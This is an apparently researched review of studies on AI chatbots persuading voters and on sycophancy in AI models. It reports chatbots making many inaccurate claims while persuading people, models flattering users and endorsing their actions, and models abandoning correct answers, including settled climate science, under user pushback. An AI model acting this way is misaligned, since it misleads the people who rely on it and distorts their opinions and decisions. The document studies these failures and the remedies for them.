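In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested both tailoring and interaction on controversial American issues, and found that neither was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their result doesn't rule out a half-point gain from tailoring, which only a huge study could detect. On interaction, they disagree with Hackenburg and colleagues, but a smaller experiment can easily miss a gain of about three points, so Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger study is probably the better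 guide.

### More facts and more errors

The instruction to use facts and evidence produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human persuaders use did worse than the bare instruction. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these techniques may work less well for an AI than for a person, because people may doubt that an AI feels any sympathy.

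Facts also help to explain the other gains in the table. Versions of the chatbot that made more checkable claims persuaded more people, and across instructions, each extra claim was associated with a further gain of 0.3 points. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. The researchers had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to use facts. For GPT-4.5, the same change in instructions lowered the share from 70% to 56% in one experiment. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version but less accurate,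 by about 12.5 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a chatbot would move opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would also make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one for the average chatbot in the study.

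The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real facts. That is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the data, false claims also gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that tries to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones, and people who can't tell which claims are false will be persuaded by the false ones too.

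### Candidates in three elections

People usually know more and feel more strongly about presidential candidates than about public sector pay. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences between candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans each talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. They rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

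The pro-Harris chatbot produced the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters that Bailey and Torres reported. The pro-Trump chatbot had less effect on likely Harris voters, shifting them by 1.51 points according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, or by more than two according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* Each chatbot also moved voters who already favoured its candidate slightly further towards that candidate, so it countered some people's opinions and, to a lesser extent, amplified others'.

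Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians before their 2025 federal election and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 presidential election, and opponents moved by about 10 points. Familiarity with the candidates could give the sceptics only part of the explanation for the difference from the American result. Trump was running for the third time, whereas Canada's Mark Carney had been in politics for only a few months. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* also reports that voters sceptical of a less familiar Massachusetts ballot measure moved by almost 15 points. But the Polish candidate Rafał Trzaskowski was already familiar to voters, having run for president in 2020.

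Facts mattered in some of these experiments too. In Canada, a chatbot that argued for Pierre Poilievre with facts raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When instructed to avoid facts, it raised the share by 2.5 points. The same instruction made no significant difference to voting intentions for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai also warn, in a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, that AI can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when it is told to be truthful. An operator could therefore give two chatbots identical instructions to argue honestly for opposing candidates, and one candidate's supporters would still hear more falsehoods.

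### A shift of four points

A four-point shift on a 100-point scale measures how far opinions moved, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Suppose 0 means a firm preference for Trump and 100 a firm preference for Harris, and a chatbot moves everyone four points towards Harris. Someone at 10 moves to 14 and still strongly prefers Trump, though slightly less than before. Someone at 48 moves to 52, switching from a slight preference for Trump to a slight preference for Harris.

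The number of converts therefore depends on how many people started close to the middle. If two in a hundred started between 46 and 50, there would be about two converts, and if 20 did, there would be about 20. An average shift of four points could also come from 90 people not moving and ten moving 40 points each. In that case, even one of those ten who started at 20 would end up on the other side.

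Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, which comes closer to measuring conversion. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. Some of these gains may have come from supporters who had not planned to vote, rather than from people who switched candidates.

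These figures also depend on the comparison group. Measured against people who talked to the rival's chatbot, the gains become 3.1 points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump. In Canada, the gains were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre, and in Poland, 9.5 for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. A voter who heard from both chatbots would probably move much less.

### Chatbots against advertisements and champion debaters

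Joshua Kalla, whose work with David Broockman found that campaigns persuade almost nobody near a general election, has since compared chatbots directly with campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The experiments covered two American issues: whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should be able to pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

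In the first experiment, some participants watched a campaign-style video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of the tuition policy, others discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Support was 13.5 percentage points higher in the advertisement group than in the control group, and 20.3 points higher in the chatbot group. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8), but every model raised support more than the advertisement did.

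A technical fault left the screen blank when the advertisement about the minimum wage should have played, so Chen and colleagues used the result of an earlier study with a similar set-up, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. By this estimate, an advertisement against raising the wage had an effect of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. This comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't assign people at random to the chatbot or the advertisement.

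These effects look much larger than Lin and colleagues' 3.9 points, but the studies measured them differently. Chen and colleagues asked people to answer on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, then counted only whether they expressed any support. A shift from indifference to mild support therefore counted as much as one from strong opposition to strong support, and a shift from strong to mild opposition didn't count.

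The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. They wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, while an advertisement of up to a minute has room for perhaps 150. The experiment shows that a chatbot conversation persuades people more than an advertisement does, but it doesn't show that an AI writes better arguments than a campaign does.

Chen and colleagues also tested telling models to use facts, which had worked so well for Hackenburg and colleagues, and found no overall benefit. The instruction slightly raised the average effect of Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it cut GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, so their finding doesn't overturn Hackenburg and colleagues' result, which covered 707. But it suggests that facts persuade less reliably than the *Science* study implies, and that the instruction's effect varies by model.

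*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), another study that Hackenburg led, compared AI with human persuaders in live conversation, a harder test than a video. The humans were a random set of online survey workers, the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

The study used typed conversations, which favour AI. A model can write several paragraphs of facts in the time a debater needs to type a sentence. In their earlier study, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI might overtake elite persuaders for this reason. Debaters also train in speaking rather than typing. A doorstep canvasser doesn't have to type, and can also draw on tone of voice and a shared neighbourhood.

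### How long the change lasts

Most of the effect of a political conversation disappears within weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some of their participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. A nine-point shift in someone's opinion, for example, would have shrunk to three or four points.

Lin and colleagues found something similar in the United States. According to a referee's summary of an earlier draft, included in the published peer-review file for their paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), about a third of the effect lasted for more than a month. A third of 3.9 points is only 1.3, but that effect would have lasted through several weeks of one of the most heavily advertised campaigns in the world, whereas the effect of Kalla and Broockman's canvassers in Ohio had disappeared by election day.

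Belief in conspiracy theories, by contrast, showed no sign of recovering two months after Costello and colleagues' conversations. One possible reason for the difference is that someone who has moved towards Harris will soon see an advertisement for Trump or talk to relatives who support him, while in a typical month few people hear a new argument that the moon landings were faked. Another possible reason, based on Zaller's account of surveys, is that the political conversations only changed which considerations were on people's minds that day.

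The longest follow-up, at 18 weeks, was in *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis. Participants discussed either legal markets in kidneys or free trade with a chatbot running the much older GPT-3.5. The chatbot used one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. After seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had an effect, but after 18 weeks there was still a change across all participants combined.

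Those last two results can both be true, because a small effect can be detectable in the whole sample but not in each quarter of it. For the same reason, the advantage of narrative at seven weeks may be due to chance. If it is real, it would complicate the case for facts, because Hackenburg and colleagues ranked persuasion techniques by their immediate effect. The thesis also found that people who vividly remembered the conversation had changed their attitudes more, whereas remembering the argument accurately made no difference. However, few people have settled opinions about kidney markets, and participants' new opinions may have lasted because nobody argued against them.

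### Changing opponents' minds and mobilising supporters

People can support a cause without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot can get people to act. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The study collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 participants. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

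People who talked to the chatbot about the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who talked to one about a neutral topic. Opinions changed much less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, about a seventh of the typical spread in people's answers.

In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support, but the worst for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies worked best for getting people to sign, at 23.7 points. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act also worked well, at 21.2 points.

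The researchers found no correlation across versions of the chatbot between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. They compared only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. The contrast between facts and the other strategies is better evidence that persuading people and getting them to act are separate tasks.

The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, but it increased signing mainly among those who had. Suppose 50 opponents of a petition rate it at 30 on average and 50 supporters rate it at 80. After they talk to the chatbot, the opponents' average rises to 38 and the supporters' stays at 80, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 42. But the number of supporters who sign rises from 5 to 20, while the number of opponents who sign rises only from 0 to 2. Researchers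 who measured only opinions would conclude that the chatbot had brought the two groups closer together, and would miss that it had mostly mobilised existing supporters.

This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers hadn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating. They did check that it wasn't just a result of supporters having no room to raise their ratings. It is also plausible, because most people won't sign a petition they have only just stopped opposing.

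The American experiment by Lin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. Neither significantly lowered it among the other side's supporters. But in Poland, stated likelihood of voting rose significantly only among Trzaskowski's supporters, and in Canada it didn't rise significantly among either candidate's supporters.

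Canadian supporters who were less than certain to vote at the start rated their likelihood of voting more than 5 points higher after talking to a chatbot that argued for their candidate. But people who give a low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the second time, whatever happens in between. Carney supporters who started at 100% could only go down, and they fell by 1.2 points. Some of the apparent increase in Canada may therefore be ordinary variation in people's answers.

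### Instructed to persuade and paid to listen

All these chatbots were instructed to argue for a side, so the results show what a campaign, a company or a government could do with AI if it tried, but little about the effect of a default assistant. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave their models no such instruction, voters didn't detectably move towards the models' positions. But the instruction is easy to give. The models in Chen and colleagues' first experiment agreed to argue for the assigned side in every conversation, whereas GPT-5.2 often refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Arguing for a lower minimum wage is usually a legitimate request, and AI developers seem to treat it as one.

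The participants had also agreed to take a paid survey, and those in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Although Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, they continued for seven on average, which suggests that people find these conversations engaging once they have started. But the researchers think that long, fact-filled conversations may be the hardest kind to bring about in ordinary life.

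None of these experiments recorded how people voted. Lin and colleagues measured intentions that people stated in a survey. The closest any of the studies came to observing political action was petition signing, which takes a minute or two. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers don't yet know whether the effect extends to higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

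## How often today's assistants agree with their users

Most of the chatbots in the political experiments argued for a side that researchers had chosen. People who use a default assistant don't assign it a side, but they often reveal their own, and its training may have inclined it to agree with them. It can agree immediately, change its answer when they object, or shift gradually toward their view over a long conversation. An assistant that does one of these may not do the others, so each must be measured separately.

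### How training can reward agreement

Companies first train a chatbot to predict text, then to imitate example answers to users' requests, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training usually comes next. People pick the better of two answers, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

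A slight preference among the raters can become a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 55% of the time. The odds that they prefer agreement are 55 to 45, or about 1.22. If the training fully achieves its mathematical goal, the result is

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 7.4. A chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. Accuracy can pull the other way, because raters also mark down answers they know to be wrong, but this only helps when they notice the error.

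In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic showed that chatbots tended to repeat the views users had stated. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found sycophancy in assistants from several companies. They also found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising even their bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some of OpenAI's testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the release checks included no specific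 test for sycophancy.

Preference training can make sycophancy worse, but it may not be the main source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose makers had published a version from each stage of training. It measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, sided with opinions a user had stated, and validated users who asked for personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the advice test, for example, OLMo 3's score rose from 53% before fine-tuning to 84% after it, and to 88% after preference training.

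The example answers may have passed on sycophancy from other models, though, because many were written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by a pattern in the models' internal activity. So the data did reward agreement, as the usual explanation holds, even if these models had mostly learned it already. The three models are much smaller than the leading assistants, whose makers don't publish the intermediate versions needed to repeat the test.

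### Agreeing at once

The most widely quoted figures come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science* that compared 11 models with people. It measured how often an answer endorsed something the user had done or planned to do, using three sets of material:

| Material | Human endorsement rate | Average for the models |
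|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 48 higher |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as deception or self-harm | No comparison | 47% |

The study's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. This almost certainly means 49 percentage points rather than a rate about one and a half times as high. The study's chart labels each model's bar with its difference from the human rate, even for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero and a relative increase would be meaningless. On the advice questions, a difference of 49 percentage points puts the models at about 87%, while a relative increase of 49% would put them at only 58%.

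The 87% rate counts only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action, according to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). For the typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 advice answers. The rest were neutral, or helped the user without commenting on the action. When the researchers instead calculated clear endorsements as a share of all answers, most models still endorsed users more often than people did, but two of the 11, a Qwen model and a small Mistral one, endorsed them less often.

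In the Reddit result, the human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the author. The models had to reply with one of two verdicts, so choosing at random would have endorsed the author about 50% of the time. The models' 51% rate shows that they were poor at recognising when the person asking was at fault. To show that they favoured that person, researchers would also need to see them blame someone else in the same dispute. When the models could answer freely, they endorsed the author in 56% of cases.

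The statements about harmful acts were single sentences taken from longer Reddit posts, so the models had little context. In one, the writer planned to leave a caller waiting for an unspecified time without explaining why. Gemini called this passive-aggressive, while GPT-5 replied, "It's okay to set that boundary." Two research assistants checked a sample of the statements, and one of them thought that 15% described nothing harmful to endorse.

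Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that companies have since replaced, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested a version of GPT-4o from before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions of 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot that had no instruction to agree. A language model rated the chatbot's messages in about 10,000 conversations, including some with a version told to be more sycophantic. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants.

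The chatbot without that instruction raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user. These figures imply that it raised a typical supporting argument about 75% of the time and a typical opposing one about 46% of the time. Users therefore heard a slanted case that still included much of the other side. Supporting arguments were significantly more common in 23 of the 30 kinds of decision, and opposing arguments in one. The chatbot was more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all 30.

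To see whether other assistants behaved the same way, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Each kind of decision had two messages, one for each leaning, so no model could score well just because users leaned towards the better choice. Their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. This is better evidence about the market than a test of a single assistant, but it covers only the first reply.

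### Giving way under pushback

An assistant may abandon a correct answer when the user objects. University College London tested this with climate science in a study for UNESCO, released at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. The 15 models answered neutral questions correctly about 90% of the time. When users repeatedly disputed the correct answers, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. Every model eventually agreed with some false claims, for example that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

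News reports on the study disagree about how often a mild objection made models abandon correct facts. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* says this happened eight times out of ten. IBTimes UK reports that, of the cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, eight in ten came at the first mild objection. The second version fits the other figures much better. A fall from 90% to between 55% and 59% means that the models lost between 34% and 39% of their correct answers. If four-fifths of those losses came at the first objection, then a mild objection overturned roughly three correct answers in ten, which is still a serious failure on settled science.

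Changing an answer isn't always a fault, because the user may be right. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an earlier test, SycEval, counted 58% of interactions as sycophantic. This figure included cases where the user's objection moved the model to the correct answer. Simply telling a model it was wrong produced the most of these corrections. Objections that cited sources produced the most switches from right to wrong, which suggests that the models did not check whether a citation supported the claim.

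Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, looked at what makes models give way. They tested 11 recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In each trial, the researchers replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback, and asked for the answer again. They also ran each trial without the pushback, because models sometimes change an answer when nobody has objected. The effect of the pushback is therefore

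effect = share of answers changed with pushback − share changed without it

The main questions were 240 short moral dilemmas, in which the model had to judge an action wrong or acceptable. These are the effects for four of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer without giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
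| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models ranked in almost unrelated orders under the two kinds of pushback. Sonnet 4.6 would look firm in a test that used only "I think the opposite", and GPT-5 mini would look firm in one that used only a mild challenge. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers under either.

Models also moved much further toward the user's opinion on questions where their own answers varied between attempts. Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on the ten dilemmas where it was least consistent, and still moved by 17.5 points on dilemmas where it had given the same answer 21 times in a row. An uncertain model has some reason to move further, but one user's opinion, given without reasons, is weak evidence about a moral question.

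Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting a mistake or giving in to the user. When a user fairly confidently stated the opposite answer, Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points, usually by working through the problem again. Haiku 4.5 gave up its right answers more often than its wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly showed no new working. Simply counting changed answers would make both models look sycophantic, although pressure made Sonnet more accurate and Haiku less accurate. Sonnet 4.6 may be unusual in this respect. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of short factual questions, found that challenges with no content led models to abandon right answers but didn't get them to correct wrong ones.

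### Long and personalised conversations

In the climate study, four-fifths of the switches came at the first objection and the rest came only after the user kept objecting, so a test that stops after one objection misses some failures. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), which tested models on scepticism about science, found that some models held firm only by accident, and that this firmness did not carry over to later turns or other topics.

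People who discuss a personal quarrel with an assistant may never object to its replies, because it has agreed with them from the start. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict over eight rounds with a chatbot told either to justify or to condemn their behaviour. The researchers then gave the same conversation histories to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and recorded how each would have replied at every round. The chatbot told to justify people's behaviour endorsed their actions at a high rate throughout, and the two commercial models did so at similar or identical rates. The agreement in these conversations therefore didn't need time to build up. But the earlier replies in each history came from the experimental chatbots, so the test can't show how a conversation would develop if GPT-5 had written all the replies.

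Many assistants now remember details from earlier conversations, which can also reveal a user's opinion, even when the new question is neutral. Perez and colleagues' test comes close to this situation. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model which of two positions it supports on a question of politics, philosophy or AI research. A model that ignored the description would match the user about half the time. When Yang and colleagues ran the test on their three models, the models sided with the user about 72% of the time before fine-tuning, and the finished versions did so between 92% and 94% of the time.

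This shows how strongly a description of the user can affect an answer, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary memory. The description states the user's views outright, whereas a memory of someone's job and hobbies only hints at them. The model must also choose one of two positions, while a real assistant could present both. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

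### What reduces sycophancy

An obvious remedy, given the formula for preference training, is to change what the training rewards. OpenAI in effect undid a bad choice of rewards when it withdrew its update. Preference training can even reduce some kinds of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three models and found that it lowered the rate at which two of them abandoned correct answers under pressure, from 53% to 48% and from 51% to 45%. In the third, the rate rose from 61% to 64%.

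Developers can also change the example answers. *Not One Belief* cites earlier work in which further training on simple artificial examples made models less sycophantic. Yang and colleagues argue that developers should start earlier, by choosing less sycophantic text for every stage of training. This follows from their finding about when sycophancy appears, but they haven't trained a model this way to see how much it would help.

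Another method, called steering, works on a model that has already been trained. Researchers compare the model's internal activity when it agrees with a user and when it doesn't, then subtract the average difference from its activity as it writes. Yang and colleagues tried this on three models with 20 prompts in which the user held a plausible but mistaken belief, and had another model score the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The scores started between 21 and 28 and fell by 6.2, 11.0 and 5.2 points, and the answers stayed coherent. Only the 11-point fall was clearly larger than chance variation. Adding the difference raised the scores of two models by more than 20 points, so steering increased sycophancy more easily than it reduced it.

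Instructions have large effects too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, telling the chatbot to be more sycophantic raised its bias towards supporting arguments from 29 to 59 percentage points. Instructions can also make a model less sycophantic, but this can easily go too far. Cheng and colleagues instructed their non-sycophantic chatbot to treat users' actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. It seldom endorsed anyone, but it would have been unfair to a user who was in the right.

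A model may hold on to a correct answer better if the conversation includes its working. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers with ones they had written. When a correct answer came with a full step-by-step calculation, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned it 4 to 6 percentage points more often with pushback than without. When the answer came with no calculation, the difference was 17 to 32 points. But if the researchers put an error into the calculation, Sonnet 4.6 also became much more likely to keep the wrong answer when a user disputed it. The benefit for correct answers was uncertain when they repeated the test on new problems.

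Any remedy that simply makes a model more stubborn also makes its mistakes harder to correct. If a model answers 90 of 100 climate questions correctly and never changes its mind, users can't talk it out of the 90 correct answers or correct the other ten. A better target is the gap between how often a model gives up wrong answers and how often it gives up right ones, which Huang and Zhang measured on arithmetic. Researchers can only measure that gap on questions with known answers, which excludes most political disagreements and family quarrels.

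## What agreeable AI does to opinions and decisions

A chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users matters most if it changes what they think or do. The main experiments seem to contradict each other. Agreeable chatbots made people's political opinions more extreme and left them more confident that they were in the right in a quarrel, but an assistant that clearly favoured its users' leanings brought their decisions closer together. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which chatbots the experiments used and what they compared them with.

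### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. Some talked to GPT-4o with no added instructions, some to a version told to affirm their view, and some to a version told to question it. A comparison group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 with 1,019 people and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

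According to Iyer, the agreeable chatbot raised the extremity of people's opinions by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points. The shifts were small, but they followed a single short conversation about subjects that Americans have argued over for decades. The gap in extremity between the two groups was about five points, and nearly half came from the disagreeable chatbot softening people's opinions.

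Rathje and colleagues had expected the default assistant to make opinions more extreme too, but Iyer reports no significant increase. The assistant may still have a small effect that the first experiment could have missed, since it had only about 270 people in each group. Conlon and Schwardmann take this research to show that standard models have no effect, and say that the instructed models only "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Batista and Griffiths cite it to support their prediction that an unmodified assistant would make people more confident, but the increases Iyer reports came from a chatbot told to agree.

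The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested whether facts or validation made opinions more extreme. Some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while the others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to an agreeable one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to a disagreeable one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ significantly. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts make opinions more extreme, which fits Batista and Griffiths' finding that the choice of examples seemed to do more harm than compliments did. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because finding a significant difference with facts and none without them doesn't prove that facts changed the effect of talking to an agreeable chatbot.

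People also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the Bayesian models of sycophancy, false confidence builds up because the user mistakes a flattering source for an impartial one. The agreeable chatbots also made people more likely to think of themselves as above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

### Quarrels

Cheng and colleagues studied a more personal opinion, whether someone is in the right in a dispute. In their study, 800 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot told to justify or condemn their behaviour, and another 1,605, in two experiments, imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. The four imagined disputes came from Reddit posts in which the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each of these participants read one reply, which either supported the poster or agreed with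 the community. They then wrote to the other person in the dispute, and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

In the imagined disputes, people who read the supportive reply rated themselves more in the right than those who read the critical one, by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. Among people discussing their own conflicts, the difference was 1.03 points (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26), which the researchers describe as an increase of about 25%. That implies average ratings of roughly 4.1 with the critical chatbot and 5.2 with the supportive one. People given supportive replies were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.34 and 1.04 points in the imagined disputes and 0.49 in the real ones. The Decoder reports that 75% of people who received the critical advice apologised or admitted fault when they wrote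 to the other person, compared with 50% of those who received the supportive advice.

The researchers also varied whether the advice sounded warm and humanlike or neutral, and whether people believed a person or an AI had written it. Neither made a detectable difference to the advice's effect. The advice had a larger effect on people who thought its source was objective.

But none of these experiments included people who received no advice. The gap in confidence between 4.1 and 5.2 may have arisen because the justifying chatbot raised people's confidence or because the condemning chatbot lowered it. People often take their own side in a quarrel, so the condemning chatbot probably accounts for some of the gap. In the Reddit disputes, where the community had blamed the author, self-doubt would bring people closer to outsiders' judgement. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at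 fault.

### Thirty kinds of decision

Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. Each participant made ten decisions chosen at random from the 30 kinds. They made about a third of the decisions without AI, a third after talking to a chatbot with no instruction to agree, and the rest after talking to one told to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and brief, so the first chatbot was similar but not identical to a default assistant.

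In one task, three strangers each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by a fifth, and the three split it equally. A dollar put into the fund pays each of them 40 cents, so the group gains 20 cents but the contributor loses 60.

One participant passed a short check that they understood the rules, said they were leaning towards contributing little, and then told the chatbot the same. It replied that holding back was tempting but would leave everyone with less if they all did it. The participant said they would normally give at least half but weren't sure the return was worth the risk. The chatbot suggested 40% to 50% as a compromise, and explained that each dollar given would cost them 60 cents, but that if everyone gave everything, each person would end up with $3.60. When the participant asked what it would do, it said that giving nothing would pay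 best, but that it would probably give a moderate amount. The participant gave $1.61.

Another participant began with the same leaning but talked to the more sycophantic version. It told them that trusting their instincts could help them feel secure, never mentioned what the group could gain, and the participant gave nothing. Two cases are too few to establish an effect, and the first participant's change of mind wasn't clearly an improvement, since it cost them almost a dollar compared with giving nothing.

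Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other. Without AI, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. A conversation with the first chatbot reduced it by 0.22, about a fifth, as the two groups moved towards each other by 0.11 and 0.10. The more sycophantic version reduced the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

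The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The narrowing was significant by a lenient test in ten of them, when chance alone would have produced one or two. The gap widened by a marginally significant amount in only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

The figure of 0.22 is probably somewhat too high, because three of the tasks offered only two options. In those tasks, a chatbot that just made people choose more randomly would narrow the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of how sure people were, the overall reduction was 0.13 standard deviations, still clearly different from zero.

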